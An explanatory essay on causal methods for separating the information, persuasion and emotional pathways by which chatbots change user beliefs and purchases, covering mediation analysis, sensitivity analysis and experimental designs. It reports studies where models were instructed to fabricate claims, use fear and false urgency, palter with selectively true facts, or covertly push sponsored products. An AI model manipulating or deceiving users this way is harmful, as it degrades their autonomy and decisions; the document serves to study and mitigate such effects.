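# Measuring how a deployed AI model changes user behavior: information, persuasion and emotional engagement

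## What are the pathways, and what does it mean for one of them to cause a change?

A chatbot built on a large language model can change what its users believe and do. Researchers measure the size of the change with randomized experiments. Finding out what produced the change is harder, because a chatbot supplies facts, argues for a conclusion and builds some sort of relationship with the user in the same messages.

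Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a savings product, talks with it for ten minutes and buys the product. Perhaps the user learned that the account pays 4.5% and charges nothing for withdrawals. Perhaps the chatbot pushed the product by opening with the yearly gain, dismissing the alternatives and repeating its argument whenever the user hesitated. Or the user may have talked to this assistant every evening for months, about work and family, and bought because a trusted companion seemed to approve. The user may also have decided to buy before opening the chat, in which case the conversation changed nothing.

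### Three pathways that overlap

A pathway is a causal route from something the model does, through a change in the user or the conversation, to the user's opinion or action. In the information pathway, the change comes from the factual claims the user receives, true or false. In the persuasion pathway, it comes from how the model argues, frames or presses a case, with the facts held fixed. In the emotional pathway, it comes from warmth, validation, rapport or attachment between user and model.

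False claims belong to the information pathway because a user who believes an invented interest rate acts on it as if it were real. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), researchers told one model to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims was 2.5 percentage points higher than with a prompt that simply asked for information, but it was not significantly more persuasive.

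The three pathways overlap, so an evaluator cannot assign each sentence of a transcript to only one of them. Facts usually reach the user as part of an argument. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. In the first three of the four experiments, the model made about 35 claims per conversation, and little of its argument would remain without the 12 or 13 that were concrete, checkable and relevant to the theory.

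Choosing which true facts to mention falls between information and persuasion. Suppose the chatbot mentions the 4.5% rate but omits that it lasts six months. By the definitions above, the omission works through information because it changes which facts the user learns. Changing only the order or emphasis of the same facts would be persuasion. But choosing what to omit takes skill, and most people would call it a persuasion technique. Psychologists call this practice paltering, which *JANUS* (2026), a test of distortion in factually grounded model output, describes as the strategic use of true statements to create misleading impressions.

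Costello and colleagues found what looks like paltering when they told a model to use only accurate arguments. The share of plainly false claims in its pro-conspiracy conversations fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, but belief in the conspiracy still rose by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 11.9 points without the instruction. The effect was smaller partly because in some conversations the model would not argue for the conspiracy. In conversations where it did, 64% of the effect remained. They attribute this remaining effect to selective emphasis and missing context, which is reasonable, though they did not vary selection separately from everything else.

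When nobody forbids lying, persuaders may rarely mislead people through selection alone. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human and AI persuaders tried to steer people to a wrong answer, and only 51 of 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements but no false ones. Misleading statements are harder to spot than false ones, so the true number is probably somewhat higher.

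Warmth also overlaps with information because it can make a fact more believable. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, point out that people may be more receptive to rational arguments from someone they trust, in which case the relationship affects them through the facts. Warmth does not always have this effect. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, gave 407 people a fictional decision about a flood-protection budget and an assistant that argued against the experts. Every participant got the same pre-written arguments, either in a neutral tone or with greetings, praise and emojis. On its own, the warm tone made the assistant less persuasive. Emojis are a poor substitute for months of conversation, so the result is weak evidence about attachment. Users also disagree about warmth.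 In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of information search with chatbots, seven participants mentioned it; four counted it against the chatbot and three in its favor.

### Persuasive effect, rational persuasion and manipulation

The word "persuasion" has several meanings in this literature. The persuasive effect of a conversation is the total shift in opinion or action it causes, through any pathway. The persuasion pathway is only the part of that shift due to argument and framing. If the chatbot states a startling interest rate in one plain sentence and the user buys as a result, the conversation had a persuasive effect, but the persuasion pathway may have contributed nothing.

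El-Sayed and colleagues instead distinguish two kinds of persuasion, rational persuasion and manipulation. Both involve outputs likely to convince users to shape, reinforce or change their behaviors, beliefs or preferences. Rational persuasion does this by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation does it by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the user's autonomy or the quality of the decision. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, defines persuasion more narrowly, as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation separately, as deception.

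Rational persuasion differs from manipulation in that it respects the user's reasoning, and this distinction applies to all three pathways. Inventing an interest rate is manipulation through information. A clear worked example of compound interest, built from facts the user already had, is rational persuasion through argument. Trust in an assistant may lead a user to consider a sound reason fairly, or it may let the assistant make a sale by hinting at hurt feelings. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that their distinction is "hard to sustain in practice", giving the example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and shames the client's body in the same session.

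The two questions can also have different answers in experimental data. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the finance experiments, participants divided a hypothetical sum between a stable fund and a risky one after either talking to Gemini 3 Pro or reading one-sided information cards. The model had instructions to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear and false urgency, in some conversations and only a hidden goal in others. Both versions were more effective than the cards at reversing people's preferred allocation and at getting them to stake a small bonus on it, and the two versions did not differ significantly on either measure. The explicit instructions did help the model strengthen views people already leaned towards.

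Akbulut and colleagues also counted the cues in the policy experiments. The cues appeared in 30.3% of responses from the model with explicit instructions and 8.8% of those from the other model, but outcomes again did not differ significantly. Their measure of "persuasive efficacy" is therefore a total effect, so a large value does not show that manipulation produced it.

### What it means to cause the purchase

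Whether the chatbot caused the purchase depends on what the same user would have done otherwise, which nobody observed. Statisticians express this with potential outcomes. Let Y(1) be 1 if the user buys after talking to the chatbot under study and 0 if not, and let Y(0) be the same user's outcome with some other chatbot instead. The causal effect on that user is Y(1) − Y(0). Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, stressed that an effect is always relative to an alternative, so "the effect of the chatbot" is undefined until the evaluator names the comparison.

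A shopping experiment shows how much this matters. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) asked frequent eBook readers to choose a book from a real catalog in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored titles first, 22.4% picked one. With a chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did. With a chatbot told to promote them, 61.2% did. The promoting chatbot therefore raised the share choosing a sponsored book by 38.8 percentage points relative to search and 34.4 relative to the neutral chatbot. The second difference is a better estimate of the effect of the instruction to persuade, because both chatbots had the same interface. The experiment closely resembles the savings example, but it did not test financial products, and a book costs far less than a bad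 investment.

Nobody can observe both potential outcomes for one person, which Holland called the fundamental problem of causal inference. Comparing the user before and after the chat does not solve this problem. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) treats the same person at two times as two different units. A headache that goes away after an aspirin might have gone away without one. Similarly, the savings customer's behavior may have changed after the chat because they were paid that morning.

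What an evaluator can estimate is an average. The total effect is the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over all users, and random assignment identifies it. Suppose a coin sends 1,000 users to the chatbot under study and 1,000 to a plainer one, and 12% and 8% of them buy. The coin takes no account of income, mood or interest in saving, so apart from chance the two groups would have behaved alike with the same chatbot. The 8% therefore stands in for what the first group would have done with the plainer one:

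average of Y(1) − average of Y(0) ≈ 12% − 8% = 4 pp

With groups of this size the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.4 to 6.6 pp.

The comparison is biased when people choose their own group. The textbook simulates 500 patients given the option of a treatment that does about half a point of harm on average. If a doctor knows how each patient will respond and treats only those who won't be harmed, the treated patients end up 2.17 points ahead of the untreated. When a coin flip decides who is treated, the difference is −0.55, close to the true average effect. Users who seek out a companion-like assistant resemble the patients the doctor picked, because they may be the people on whom it works.

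An A/B test is a randomized comparison of two versions of a product among its ordinary users. A company might send half its customers to the current chatbot and half to a new one, and count the purchases in each half.

The treatment is what the evaluator varies, here the version of the chatbot. It has to be well defined. "A warmer chatbot" is too vague because it could mean one that uses emojis, gives praise or remembers last week's conversation, and each might have a different effect. The outcome is the final opinion or action, here the purchase. A study's result can depend on which outcome it measures. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people rated AI advisers as more convincing than human ones but made the same donation decisions with either, or with no advice. Effects on opinions also don't reliably predict effects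 on actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that the two were uncorrelated.

The mediator is the intermediate change through which the treatment may work, such as a change in what the user believes about the interest rate, how strong the case seems, or how much the user trusts the assistant. A pathway carries an effect only if the treatment changes the mediator and the mediator changes the outcome. Yazan and colleagues found that people who trusted the assistant more were also more persuaded, but they found no effect of the warm tone on persuasion through trust. A correlation between trust and opening a savings account would therefore not show that a warm tone makes users more likely to open one.

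A mediator can also be part of the conversation itself. Among the selling tactics that Salvi and colleagues measured, hedging about the unsponsored books was the strongest predictor of a sponsored choice. But the models chose when to hedge, so this is an association and may partly reflect which customers prompted the hedging. Randomizing the treatment does not randomize the mediator, and the usual methods for splitting a total effect into direct and mediated parts rely on assumptions that *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality* (Imai, Keele and colleagues, 2011) describes as untestable.

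Even perfect data might not show a single share of a purchase that was due to each pathway. EGAP's methods guide, *10 Things You Need to Know About Causal Inference*, describes causes as non-rival, meaning that one purchase can have several causes, each of which made the difference. Suppose 8% of users buy from a plain chatbot, 9% when it gives extra facts, 8% when it is only warm, and 12% when it does both. The combined effect is 4 percentage points. Adding the facts first attributes 1 point to the facts and 3 to warmth, while adding warmth first attributes all 4 to the facts. Some users bought only because a warm chatbot gave them extra facts, and their purchases can't be divided between the two pathways.

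### Why an evaluator needs the pathway

The total effect can establish that a chatbot sells savings products, but choosing how to reduce unwelcome sales requires knowing which pathway caused them. If false or missing facts caused the 4 pp effect, the remedy is to check accuracy and require the chatbot to state the terms in full. If persuasive technique caused it, the company has to limit how hard the model may advocate. If users' attachment to the chatbot caused it, the company has to change the model's character, specifically how it talks about its bond with the user and whether it sells anything to people who treat it as a friend.

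A remedy aimed at the wrong pathway can fail completely. The assistant in the flood-budget experiment made only arguments of opinion and no factual claims, so an accuracy check would have found nothing to correct. Yet most participants who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the chat. Every participant talked to an assistant, so some of those reversals may have come from being asked twice. Salvi and colleagues tried the standard remedy for advertising, a warning and a "Sponsored" label on the promoted books. With the label, 55.5% of people chose a promoted book, not significantly fewer than the 61.2% who did without it. The chatbot promoted the books in much the same way with or without the label.

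## What must be assumed to split an effect into direct and indirect parts?

Suppose a company randomly gives half its customers a warm chatbot and the other half a plain one, and more users of the warm one buy a savings product. To find out how much of the difference came through trust, researchers usually ask every user how much they trust the chatbot, then statistically split the total effect into a part that ran through trust and a part that did not. This method, called mediation analysis, relies on an untestable assumption about why some users trust the chatbot more than others.

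### Direct and indirect effects

Let T be 1 if a user gets the warm chatbot and 0 if the user gets the plain one. M is the user's trust, which would be M(1) after talking to the warm chatbot and M(0) after talking to the plain one. Y(t, m) is the outcome the user would have with chatbot t and trust m. The potential outcome Y(1) is short for Y(1, M(1)), the outcome when the user gets the warm chatbot and has whatever trust it produces.

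The natural indirect effect keeps the chatbot the same and changes only the user's trust, from the level the plain chatbot would produce to the level the warm one would:

natural indirect effect = Y(t, M(1)) − Y(t, M(0))

The natural direct effect changes the chatbot and keeps trust at the level that one of the two would produce:

natural direct effect = Y(1, M(t)) − Y(0, M(t))

With t = 1 in the first formula and t = 0 in the second, the two add up to the total effect:

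Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) = [Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))] + [Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))]

Both brackets contain Y(1, M(0)), the outcome for a user who talks to the warm chatbot but has the trust that the plain one would have produced. Nobody can observe this outcome, because the evaluator can only learn a user's M(0) by giving them the plain chatbot, and then they are no longer in the warm group. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, credits Robins and Greenland with the point that an evaluator would have to test the same people twice. Random assignment makes this unnecessary for estimating the total effect, but Y(1, M(0)) is still not observed in any group.

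An evaluator can also split the effect the other way, with t = 0 in the first formula and t = 1 in the second. As in the earlier example of facts and warmth, the two splits give different results when the causes reinforce each other. If a user trusts a chatbot only when it is warm, and buys only when it is warm and she trusts it, her purchase is entirely an indirect effect under the first split and entirely a direct effect under the second.

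The controlled direct effect, Y(1, m) − Y(0, m), sets trust to the same level m for everyone. Pearl illustrates how it differs from the natural direct effect with a drug that works only in combination with aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug. The drug has no natural direct effect on this patient, because without it the patient wouldn't take aspirin. It does have a controlled direct effect if a doctor gives the patient aspirin with or without the drug. A company needs the controlled effect if it can bring every user to the same level of trust, perhaps with a strong warning. To find out how many sales would remain if warmth stopped raising trust, it needs the natural direct effect.

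There is no controlled indirect effect, because the chatbot can still affect the user in other ways whatever level trust is fixed at. An evaluator can subtract the controlled direct effect from the total effect. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (Miles, 2022) describes the difference as the part of the total effect that would disappear if everyone's trust were fixed at m, which is useful for policy but does not measure mediation.

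### From regressions to definitions

Social scientists were estimating indirect effects long before anyone defined them in this way. The most popular method comes from Baron and Kenny (1986), who fitted three regressions:

Y = a₁ + b₁T + e₁

M = a₂ + b₂T + e₂

Y = a₃ + b₃T + cM + e₃

Here the a's are constants and the e's are whatever the equations leave unexplained. b₂ is the effect of the chatbot on trust, and c is the difference in outcome that goes with one more point of trust among users of the same chatbot. The product b₂ × c is the estimated indirect effect, and b₃ is the direct effect.

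Robins and Greenland (1992) defined the direct effect in terms of potential outcomes and called it the "pure" direct effect. As *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) recounts, Pearl adopted their definition in 2001, renamed the effect "natural" and showed how to estimate it under stronger assumptions. In *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010) connected the two traditions by proving that b₂ × c equals the average natural indirect effect if the equations are linear, the two ways of splitting the effect agree and an assumption called sequential ignorability holds. They also showed that Baron and Kenny's first regression, which tests for a total effect, is unnecessary. For example, a chatbot's warmth could increase sales through trust and reduce them by the same amount by seeming unprofessional,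 so the total effect would be zero even though trust mattered.

Assuming linearity is restrictive because a purchase is a yes-or-no outcome. In 2011 Imai and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which a negative news story about a Latino immigrant made Americans more anxious and more opposed to immigration. The story raised the probability of preferring less immigration by 0.195. Multiplying coefficients from a nonlinear model gave an "indirect effect" through anxiety of 0.347, well above the total effect. The correct calculation gave 0.105, or 54% of the total, assuming sequential ignorability.

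### Sequential ignorability

The assumption has two halves. X stands for the user characteristics that the evaluator measured before the conversation, such as age and income. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and the bar (|) means "among users with the same".

{Y(t′, m), M(t)} ⊥ T | X

Y(t′, m) ⊥ M(t) | T, X

The first line treats the chatbot a user gets as random among users with the same X, which the coin flip guarantees. The second line treats trust as random among users with the same X and chatbot. Each chatbot must also have some users at every level of trust, or there would be nobody to compare.

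The assumption makes it possible to calculate the missing outcome. Suppose again that 12% of users buy from the warm chatbot and 8% from the plain one, and that trust is simply present or absent. With the warm chatbot, 60% of users trust it; 16% of those who do and 6% of those who don't buy the product. With the plain chatbot, 30% trust it, and the purchase rates are 15% and 5%. The evaluator combines the warm chatbot's purchase rates with the plain chatbot's share of trusting users:

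average of Y(1, M(0)) ≈ 0.30 × 16% + 0.70 × 6% = 9%

The indirect effect is then 12 − 9 = 3 percentage points and the direct effect is 9 − 8 = 1 point. But nobody observed the 9%. The calculation assumes that the users who trusted the warm chatbot would, without that trust, have behaved like the users who distrusted it.

Randomizing the chatbot does not ensure that this assumption holds. Among users randomly assigned the warm chatbot, trust still depended on each person's temperament, experience and mood, which may also affect what they buy. Imai and colleagues point out that in the immigration experiment, a fearful disposition could make people both more anxious after the story and more hostile to immigration.

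A small example shows how much damage this can do. Let the outcome be a user's rating of the savings product, and let U be an agreeable temperament that the evaluator did not measure:

M = 2T + U + noise

Y = 4T + 2U + noise

U and the noise in M each have variance 1, and all the noise is independent. Trust does not appear in the second equation, so raising a user's trust would not change the rating. The true indirect effect is 0 and the true direct effect is 4.

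Suppose the evaluator regresses the rating on the chatbot and trust. Among users of the same chatbot, trust has a variance of 2, half from temperament and half from noise. Its covariance with the rating is also 2, because a user who is one point more agreeable reports one more point of trust and gives a rating two points higher. The coefficient on trust is 2 ÷ 2 = 1. The warm chatbot raises trust by 2, so the estimated indirect effect is 2 × 1 = 2, and the estimated direct effect is the remaining 2. The evaluator would report that trust mediated half the effect, although it mediated none.

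A larger sample would only make the wrong estimate more precise. Measuring temperament before the chat and adding it to the regression would solve the problem, because the coefficient on trust would fall to zero. But the evaluator has to think of every such trait and measure it well.

Confounding can also hide a pathway that exists. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 274 Americans to either a tutorial in which they played a language model going through training or a video on the history of AI. A chatbot then tried to persuade them to donate to charity, hand over money for no stated reason or book a featured hotel. Participants knew no real money would change hands. The tutorial cut the odds of being persuaded by 42% and raised self-reported AI literacy. But neither literacy nor trust in AI predicted who was persuaded, and the estimated indirect effects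 were close to zero.

For trust, this result comes largely from the randomization, since the tutorial and the video left people with about the same average trust. The result for literacy depends on the second half of sequential ignorability. People who are keen on AI may rate their literacy highly and also be more willing to go along with a chatbot, which could hide any protective effect of literacy. Fan and colleagues adjusted for earlier experience with AI and trust in it, which addresses some of this problem but perhaps not all of it.

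The assumption can also fail just because people respond differently. Imai and colleagues construct a population in which the treatment raises the mediator by 0.2 on average and the mediator raises the outcome by 0.2 on average, yet the average indirect effect is −0.2. In the chatbot example, 30% of users trust the assistant only if it is warm, and trusting it stops them from buying. Another 60% buy only if they trust the assistant, but warmth doesn't change their trust. For the last 10%, warmth makes them lose trust, which leads them to buy. Multiplying the two averages gives the wrong sign because they come mostly from different people.

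### Mediators that cause one another

An evaluator who wants to separate the effects of information, persuasion and emotion needs several mediators. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues, 2014) describes a similar problem in medicine, where the effect of heavy drinking on blood pressure is split into parts that run through body mass, a liver enzyme and all other pathways.

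Splitting the effect is manageable if the mediators don't affect each other, but in a conversation they almost certainly do. Users who learn something useful trust the assistant more, and then take in more of what it says. Learning therefore confounds the relationship between trust and the outcome, and the assistant also affects learning.

An analysis that leaves out learning attributes learning's effect to trust. Measuring learning does not solve the problem, because the X in sequential ignorability can include only characteristics from before the treatment. Suppose that half of all users learn the interest rate, whichever chatbot they get. Everyone who gets the warm chatbot trusts it, but users of the plain one trust it only if they learned the rate. Nobody buys from the plain chatbot. Suppose also that the evaluator knows that users of the warm chatbot buy only if they both know the rate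 and trust the assistant. Half of the warm chatbot's users buy, so the total effect is 50 percentage points.

To find the indirect effect through trust, the evaluator must work out how many users of the warm chatbot would still buy if each had the trust that the plain one would have produced. That depends on something the experiment can't show:

- If the same people learn from both chatbots, the buyers would have trusted the plain one too. All of them would still buy, and the indirect effect is 0.
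- If warmth helps half of the users to learn and distracts the other half, the people who learn from the warm chatbot are exactly those who would have distrusted the plain one. None of them would still buy, and the indirect effect is 50 points.

Both populations produce identical data, because each person's first conversation can be with only one of the chatbots. Statisticians say the effect is not identified, meaning that even unlimited data would not determine it. Any solution needs what Miles calls a cross-world assumption, about how a person's response to one treatment relates to their response to the other. Miles notes that no data could falsify such an assumption. Experimenters could enforce it only by randomizing the mediator, but then they could not see how the treatment changes the mediator.

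If learning always came before trust and trust never affected learning, an evaluator could still estimate some of the paths, according to *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (2022): the effect through learning, including any trust that learning creates, and the effect through trust alone. This also requires that no unmeasured variable confounds any of the relationships. Most chats don't have this order, because trust after one message affects what the user learns from the next, which in turn affects trust.

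Interventional effects avoid the cross-world problem by changing the question. They don't give each user the trust that the same user would have had with the plain chatbot. They give each user a level drawn at random from the levels found among similar users of the plain chatbot. Write G(1) and G(0) for random draws from the trust that the warm and plain chatbots produce:

interventional indirect effect = average of Y(1, G(1)) − average of Y(1, G(0))

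In the example, a user drawn at random from the plain chatbot's group is trusting half the time. Half of the warm chatbot's users know the rate, and half of those would be assigned trust by such a draw, so 25% would buy. The interventional indirect effect is 50 − 25 = 25 percentage points in both populations, and the experiment's data are enough to calculate it.

But in the first population, no user's purchase depended on the trust that warmth added. Miles shows that an interventional indirect effect can be nonzero even when no individual has an indirect effect. The interventional effects also do not always add up to the ordinary total effect. They predict what would happen if a company changed how common trust is among its users, which may be what the company needs to know to make a decision, but they do not explain why particular people bought.

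Vansteelandt and Daniel (2017), in *Interventional effects for mediation analysis with multiple mediators*, extended the approach to several mediators without requiring the evaluator to know which mediator causes which. *Understanding how digital mental health interventions can be optimised* applies it to the CONEMO trials of a digital mental health program, and includes an effect through each mediator and an effect through the mediators' dependence on one another. The CONEMO researchers also considered more than thirty baseline characteristics as possible confounders, because using interventional effects does not remove confounding by an unmeasured trait. In the example with the agreeable temperament, interventional effects would give the same wrong answer of 2.

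### Self-reports and their timing

In practice, the evaluator measures each user's trust in the assistant with a survey answer on a seven-point scale, rather than knowing it exactly as we have assumed so far. Suppose that 2 of the 4 points of the total effect go through trust, that hidden temperament plays no role, and that each extra point of trust raises the rating by 1. If the survey answer equals true trust plus random error, and the error has the same variance as true trust among users of the same chatbot, the estimated coefficient on trust falls from 1 to ½. The estimated indirect effect then falls from 2 to 1, and the estimated direct effect rises from 2 to 3.

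With several mediators, measurement error can also cause part of one pathway's effect to be attributed to another. Evaluators can measure learning quite well with a quiz, but may measure trust or attachment with only one or two survey questions. If users who learn more also trust more, a regression that includes both will attribute some of trust's effect to learning, overstating the information pathway. Omitting a mediator causes a similar problem. The research-methods blog Data Colada warns that a measured mediator picks up the effects of any unmeasured ones that correlate with it, and considers this very likely.

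The mediator should also be measured before the outcome, because a user's decision can change how they describe the conversation. Someone who has just opened a savings account has a reason to say that the assistant seemed trustworthy. This bias is hard to avoid when researchers ask about the mediator and the outcome in one questionnaire. *A Systematic Review of the Reporting Quality of Observational Studies* examined 50 mediation studies and found that 32 had measured both at the same time.

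In their experiment, Fan and colleagues asked about literacy and trust before the chatbot tried to persuade anyone, and neither predicted the decision. After the decision, they asked how truthful, respectful and persuasive the chatbot had been, and nearly all of these ratings were associated with the decision. Impressions formed during the chat may have mattered more than general attitudes to AI. But people who had agreed to pay may also have justified their choice by rating the chatbot highly, and the data can't separate these explanations.

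Asking users to explain their decisions is no better. In the same study, participants gave practical or personal reasons, such as staying within budget or caring about children, more often than reasons to do with the AI. The chatbot may still have had a large influence, since a good persuader would supply such reasons.

### Sensitivity analysis and its critics

Since no test can confirm sequential ignorability, Imai and colleagues (2010) proposed asking how badly it would have to fail before the conclusion changed. Their measure is ρ (rho), the correlation between e₂ and e₃, the unexplained parts of trust and of the outcome in the second and third regressions. Sequential ignorability implies that ρ is zero. A trait like agreeableness, which raises both trust and the rating, makes it positive. For each assumed value of ρ, their formula gives the indirect effect:

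indirect effect = (b₂σ₁/σ₂) × [r − ρ√((1 − r²)/(1 − ρ²))]

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of e₁ and e₂, and r is the correlation between them. The evaluator can estimate all of these from the data, but not ρ. If the noise in the rating also has a variance of 1 in the example with the hidden temperament, then r is 0.63 and the results are:

| Assumed ρ | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
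|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| 0.63 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 0.8 | −1.3 | 5.3 |

The indirect effect is zero only when ρ equals r. In this example the true ρ is 0.63, so the correct answer is in the table, but we can't tell from the data which row it is. Imai and colleagues prove that, without assuming the second half of sequential ignorability, the data are compatible with any ρ between −1 and 1 and with an indirect effect of any size.

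The evaluator therefore has to judge which values of ρ are plausible, which is easier when ρ is expressed as the influence of a hidden trait. The square of ρ is the share of the unexplained variation in trust that the trait accounts for, multiplied by its share of the unexplained variation in the outcome. Here temperament accounts for 50% of the unexplained variation in trust and 80% of that in the rating, so ρ² is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and ρ is about 0.63. Many evaluators would think it unlikely that one trait matters so much, and would wrongly keep the finding that trust mediated half the effect. By comparison, the estimated effect through anxiety in the immigration experiment would disappear at a ρ of 0.43.

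Knowing the likely direction of the confounding can be more useful. Imai and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which 136 students saw a news story that framed a Ku Klux Klan rally as either a matter of free speech or a threat to public order. The public-order version appeared to reduce tolerance of the rally by making students care more about order, and only a ρ below −0.68 would reverse that conclusion. The obvious unmeasured trait was conservatism, which probably increases both concern for order and tolerance of the Klan. That would make ρ positive, so the true effect would be stronger than the estimate. With chatbots, the obvious traits would make an estimated effect through trust too large, because agreeable or lonely people may trust an assistant more and also follow its advice more readily.

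Some methodologists think that researchers should give up this kind of analysis. *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (Bullock, Green and Ha, 2010) argues that mediation analyses of nonexperimental data are likely to be biased, and that even experiments on the mediators can't remove every threat of bias. *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative* (Bullock and Green, 2021) notes that nearly every issue of the leading journals in social and personality psychology contains an analysis of measured mediators, although statisticians have for decades criticized the assumptions of such analyses as implausible. It recommends an experimental approach instead, in which researchers vary the features of the treatment.

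Imai and colleagues (2011) acknowledge the difficulties but think studying mechanisms is too important to abandon. They reply that most research relies on some untestable assumption, and that sensitivity analysis at least shows readers how much the results depend on this one. *A cautionary note on the power of the test* goes further and would require sensitivity analysis in every mediation analysis.

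This is a good reply when the possible confounder is a trait that users bring to the conversation. A critic can name the trait, estimate how strongly it affects trust and purchases, and check whether the result still holds. The reply is much weaker when one mediator causes another, because Imai and colleagues designed the standard ρ analysis only for confounders that precede the treatment. In the immigration experiment, the threshold of 0.43 does not account for the possibility that the story changed people's beliefs about the economic cost of immigration and that those beliefs made them anxious.

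Researchers have developed other sensitivity analyses for some of these cases. *Causal sensitivity analyses for indirect and spillover mediation effects in cluster-randomized trials* (2026) deals with patients who affect one another. Earlier work had assumed no link between one patient's mediator under treatment and the other patients' mediators without it. This link can't be observed, so the paper's analysis varies it. Such methods show how much the result changes when the assumption changes, but they can't supply the missing observations. Imai and colleagues acknowledge this and propose new experimental designs, so they disagree with Bullock and Green more about whether the existing evidence is worth having than about what would be better. For a chatbot, a mediated share is worth reporting only with the value of ρ that would reduce it to zero and some evidence on whether the other mediators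 came first.

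## Can an experiment change one pathway and leave the others alone?

An evaluator can try to change how much users trust a chatbot, instead of measuring the trust they already have. *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) proposes designs that vary both the chatbot and the user's trust within one study. Separate experiments could show that the warm chatbot raises trust and that more trust leads to more purchases. According to the paper, though, those two results generally aren't enough to show that the chatbot increases purchases by raising trust, because the two effects may occur in different people. The earlier example, where multiplying the averages gave the wrong sign, had this problem.

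### Setting the user's trust

In the parallel design, the evaluator randomly splits participants between two experiments. In the first, the evaluator randomly assigns each person one of two chatbots and lets trust develop on its own, which gives the total effect. In the second, the evaluator randomly assigns both the chatbot and the person's level of trust. This gives the controlled direct effect, because it compares the two chatbots among people with the same trust. The indirect effect is the difference between the two results.

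In the savings example, 12% of users bought from the warm chatbot and 8% from the plain one, and mediation analysis put the indirect effect through trust at 3 percentage points. Suppose the evaluator now assigns trust to a further group and finds these purchase rates:

| Assigned trust | Warm chatbot | Plain chatbot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 13% | 10% | 3 pp |
| Distrusting | 10% | 7% | 3 pp |

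The direct effect is 3 points at either level of trust, so the indirect effect is 4 − 3 = 1 point. The earlier estimate was too high because users who came to trust the assistant on their own were more likely to buy anyway.

This subtraction relies on two assumptions. The first, consistency, is that a user makes the same decision whether their trust arose naturally or the evaluator produced it. The second, no interaction, is that for each user, trust has the same effect on the purchase with either chatbot. Both differences in the table are 3 points, which supports no interaction on average, but the assumption has to hold for every individual. Imai and colleagues construct a population that passes the check on averages, yet the subtraction gives an indirect effect of 0 when the true effect for everyone is 1, the largest possible.

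Such interactions do seem to occur with chatbots. In an interview in To Vima, the researcher David Rand described unpublished experiments in which a condescending tone made a chatbot somewhat worse at reducing conspiracy beliefs when people knew they were talking to an AI, but made no difference when they thought they were talking to an expert.

The crossover design avoids the no-interaction assumption by having each participant talk to both chatbots. The evaluator randomizes the order and records the participant's trust and decision after the first conversation. The participant then talks to the other chatbot while the evaluator holds trust at its level from the first conversation. For participants who started with the plain chatbot, the second decision is Y(1, M(0)), which an ordinary experiment can never observe. If 11% of them buy, the indirect effect is 12 − 11 = 1 point.

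The first conversation must not affect the second decision, but with chatbots it usually will. A user who learned the interest rate from the plain chatbot still knows it when using the warm one, and a user who has opened an account may not want another. A long gap between conversations helps with some outcomes. Imai and colleagues cite a survey that asked the same people about high-skilled and low-skilled immigrants two weeks apart and found little carry-over. The evaluator can also check for carry-over by not manipulating trust in some of the second conversations and comparing the results with those of people who used that chatbot first.

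Both designs also require the evaluator to set the mediator exactly. In one of the paper's examples, researchers used magnetic pulses to suppress a brain region while people decided whether to accept unfair offers. Everyone wore the same apparatus, and nobody knew whether it was active. An evaluator has no comparable way to set a user's trust in an assistant.

The mediator is easier to set when it is a document. To study racial discrimination in hiring, Imai and colleagues suggest taking real résumés from Black applicants and sending them to employers under either the original names or white-sounding ones. This changes the perceived race but not the qualifications. Similarly, an evaluator could show new readers the replies that a plain chatbot wrote, with or without a friendly greeting. The facts and arguments would stay the same, but because the replies are recorded, readers couldn't get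 answers to their own questions.

### Encouragement designs

Usually the evaluator can only raise or lower trust slightly, for instance by showing some users a favorable review of the assistant and others a critical one. The parallel encouragement design keeps the parallel design's two experiments, but instead of assigning users a level of trust, it randomly assigns them to be encouraged to trust the assistant more, encouraged to trust it less, or given no encouragement.

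This design assumes that the encouragement affects the outcome only through the mediator it was meant to change (the exclusion restriction) and that it never moves that mediator in the wrong direction for anyone (monotonicity). Both assumptions can fail. Psychologists sometimes try to raise anxiety by asking people to write about a frightening event. In a study of attitudes to immigration, participants might take the task as a hint that immigration is dangerous, which would violate the exclusion restriction. The writing might also calm some of them, which would violate monotonicity.

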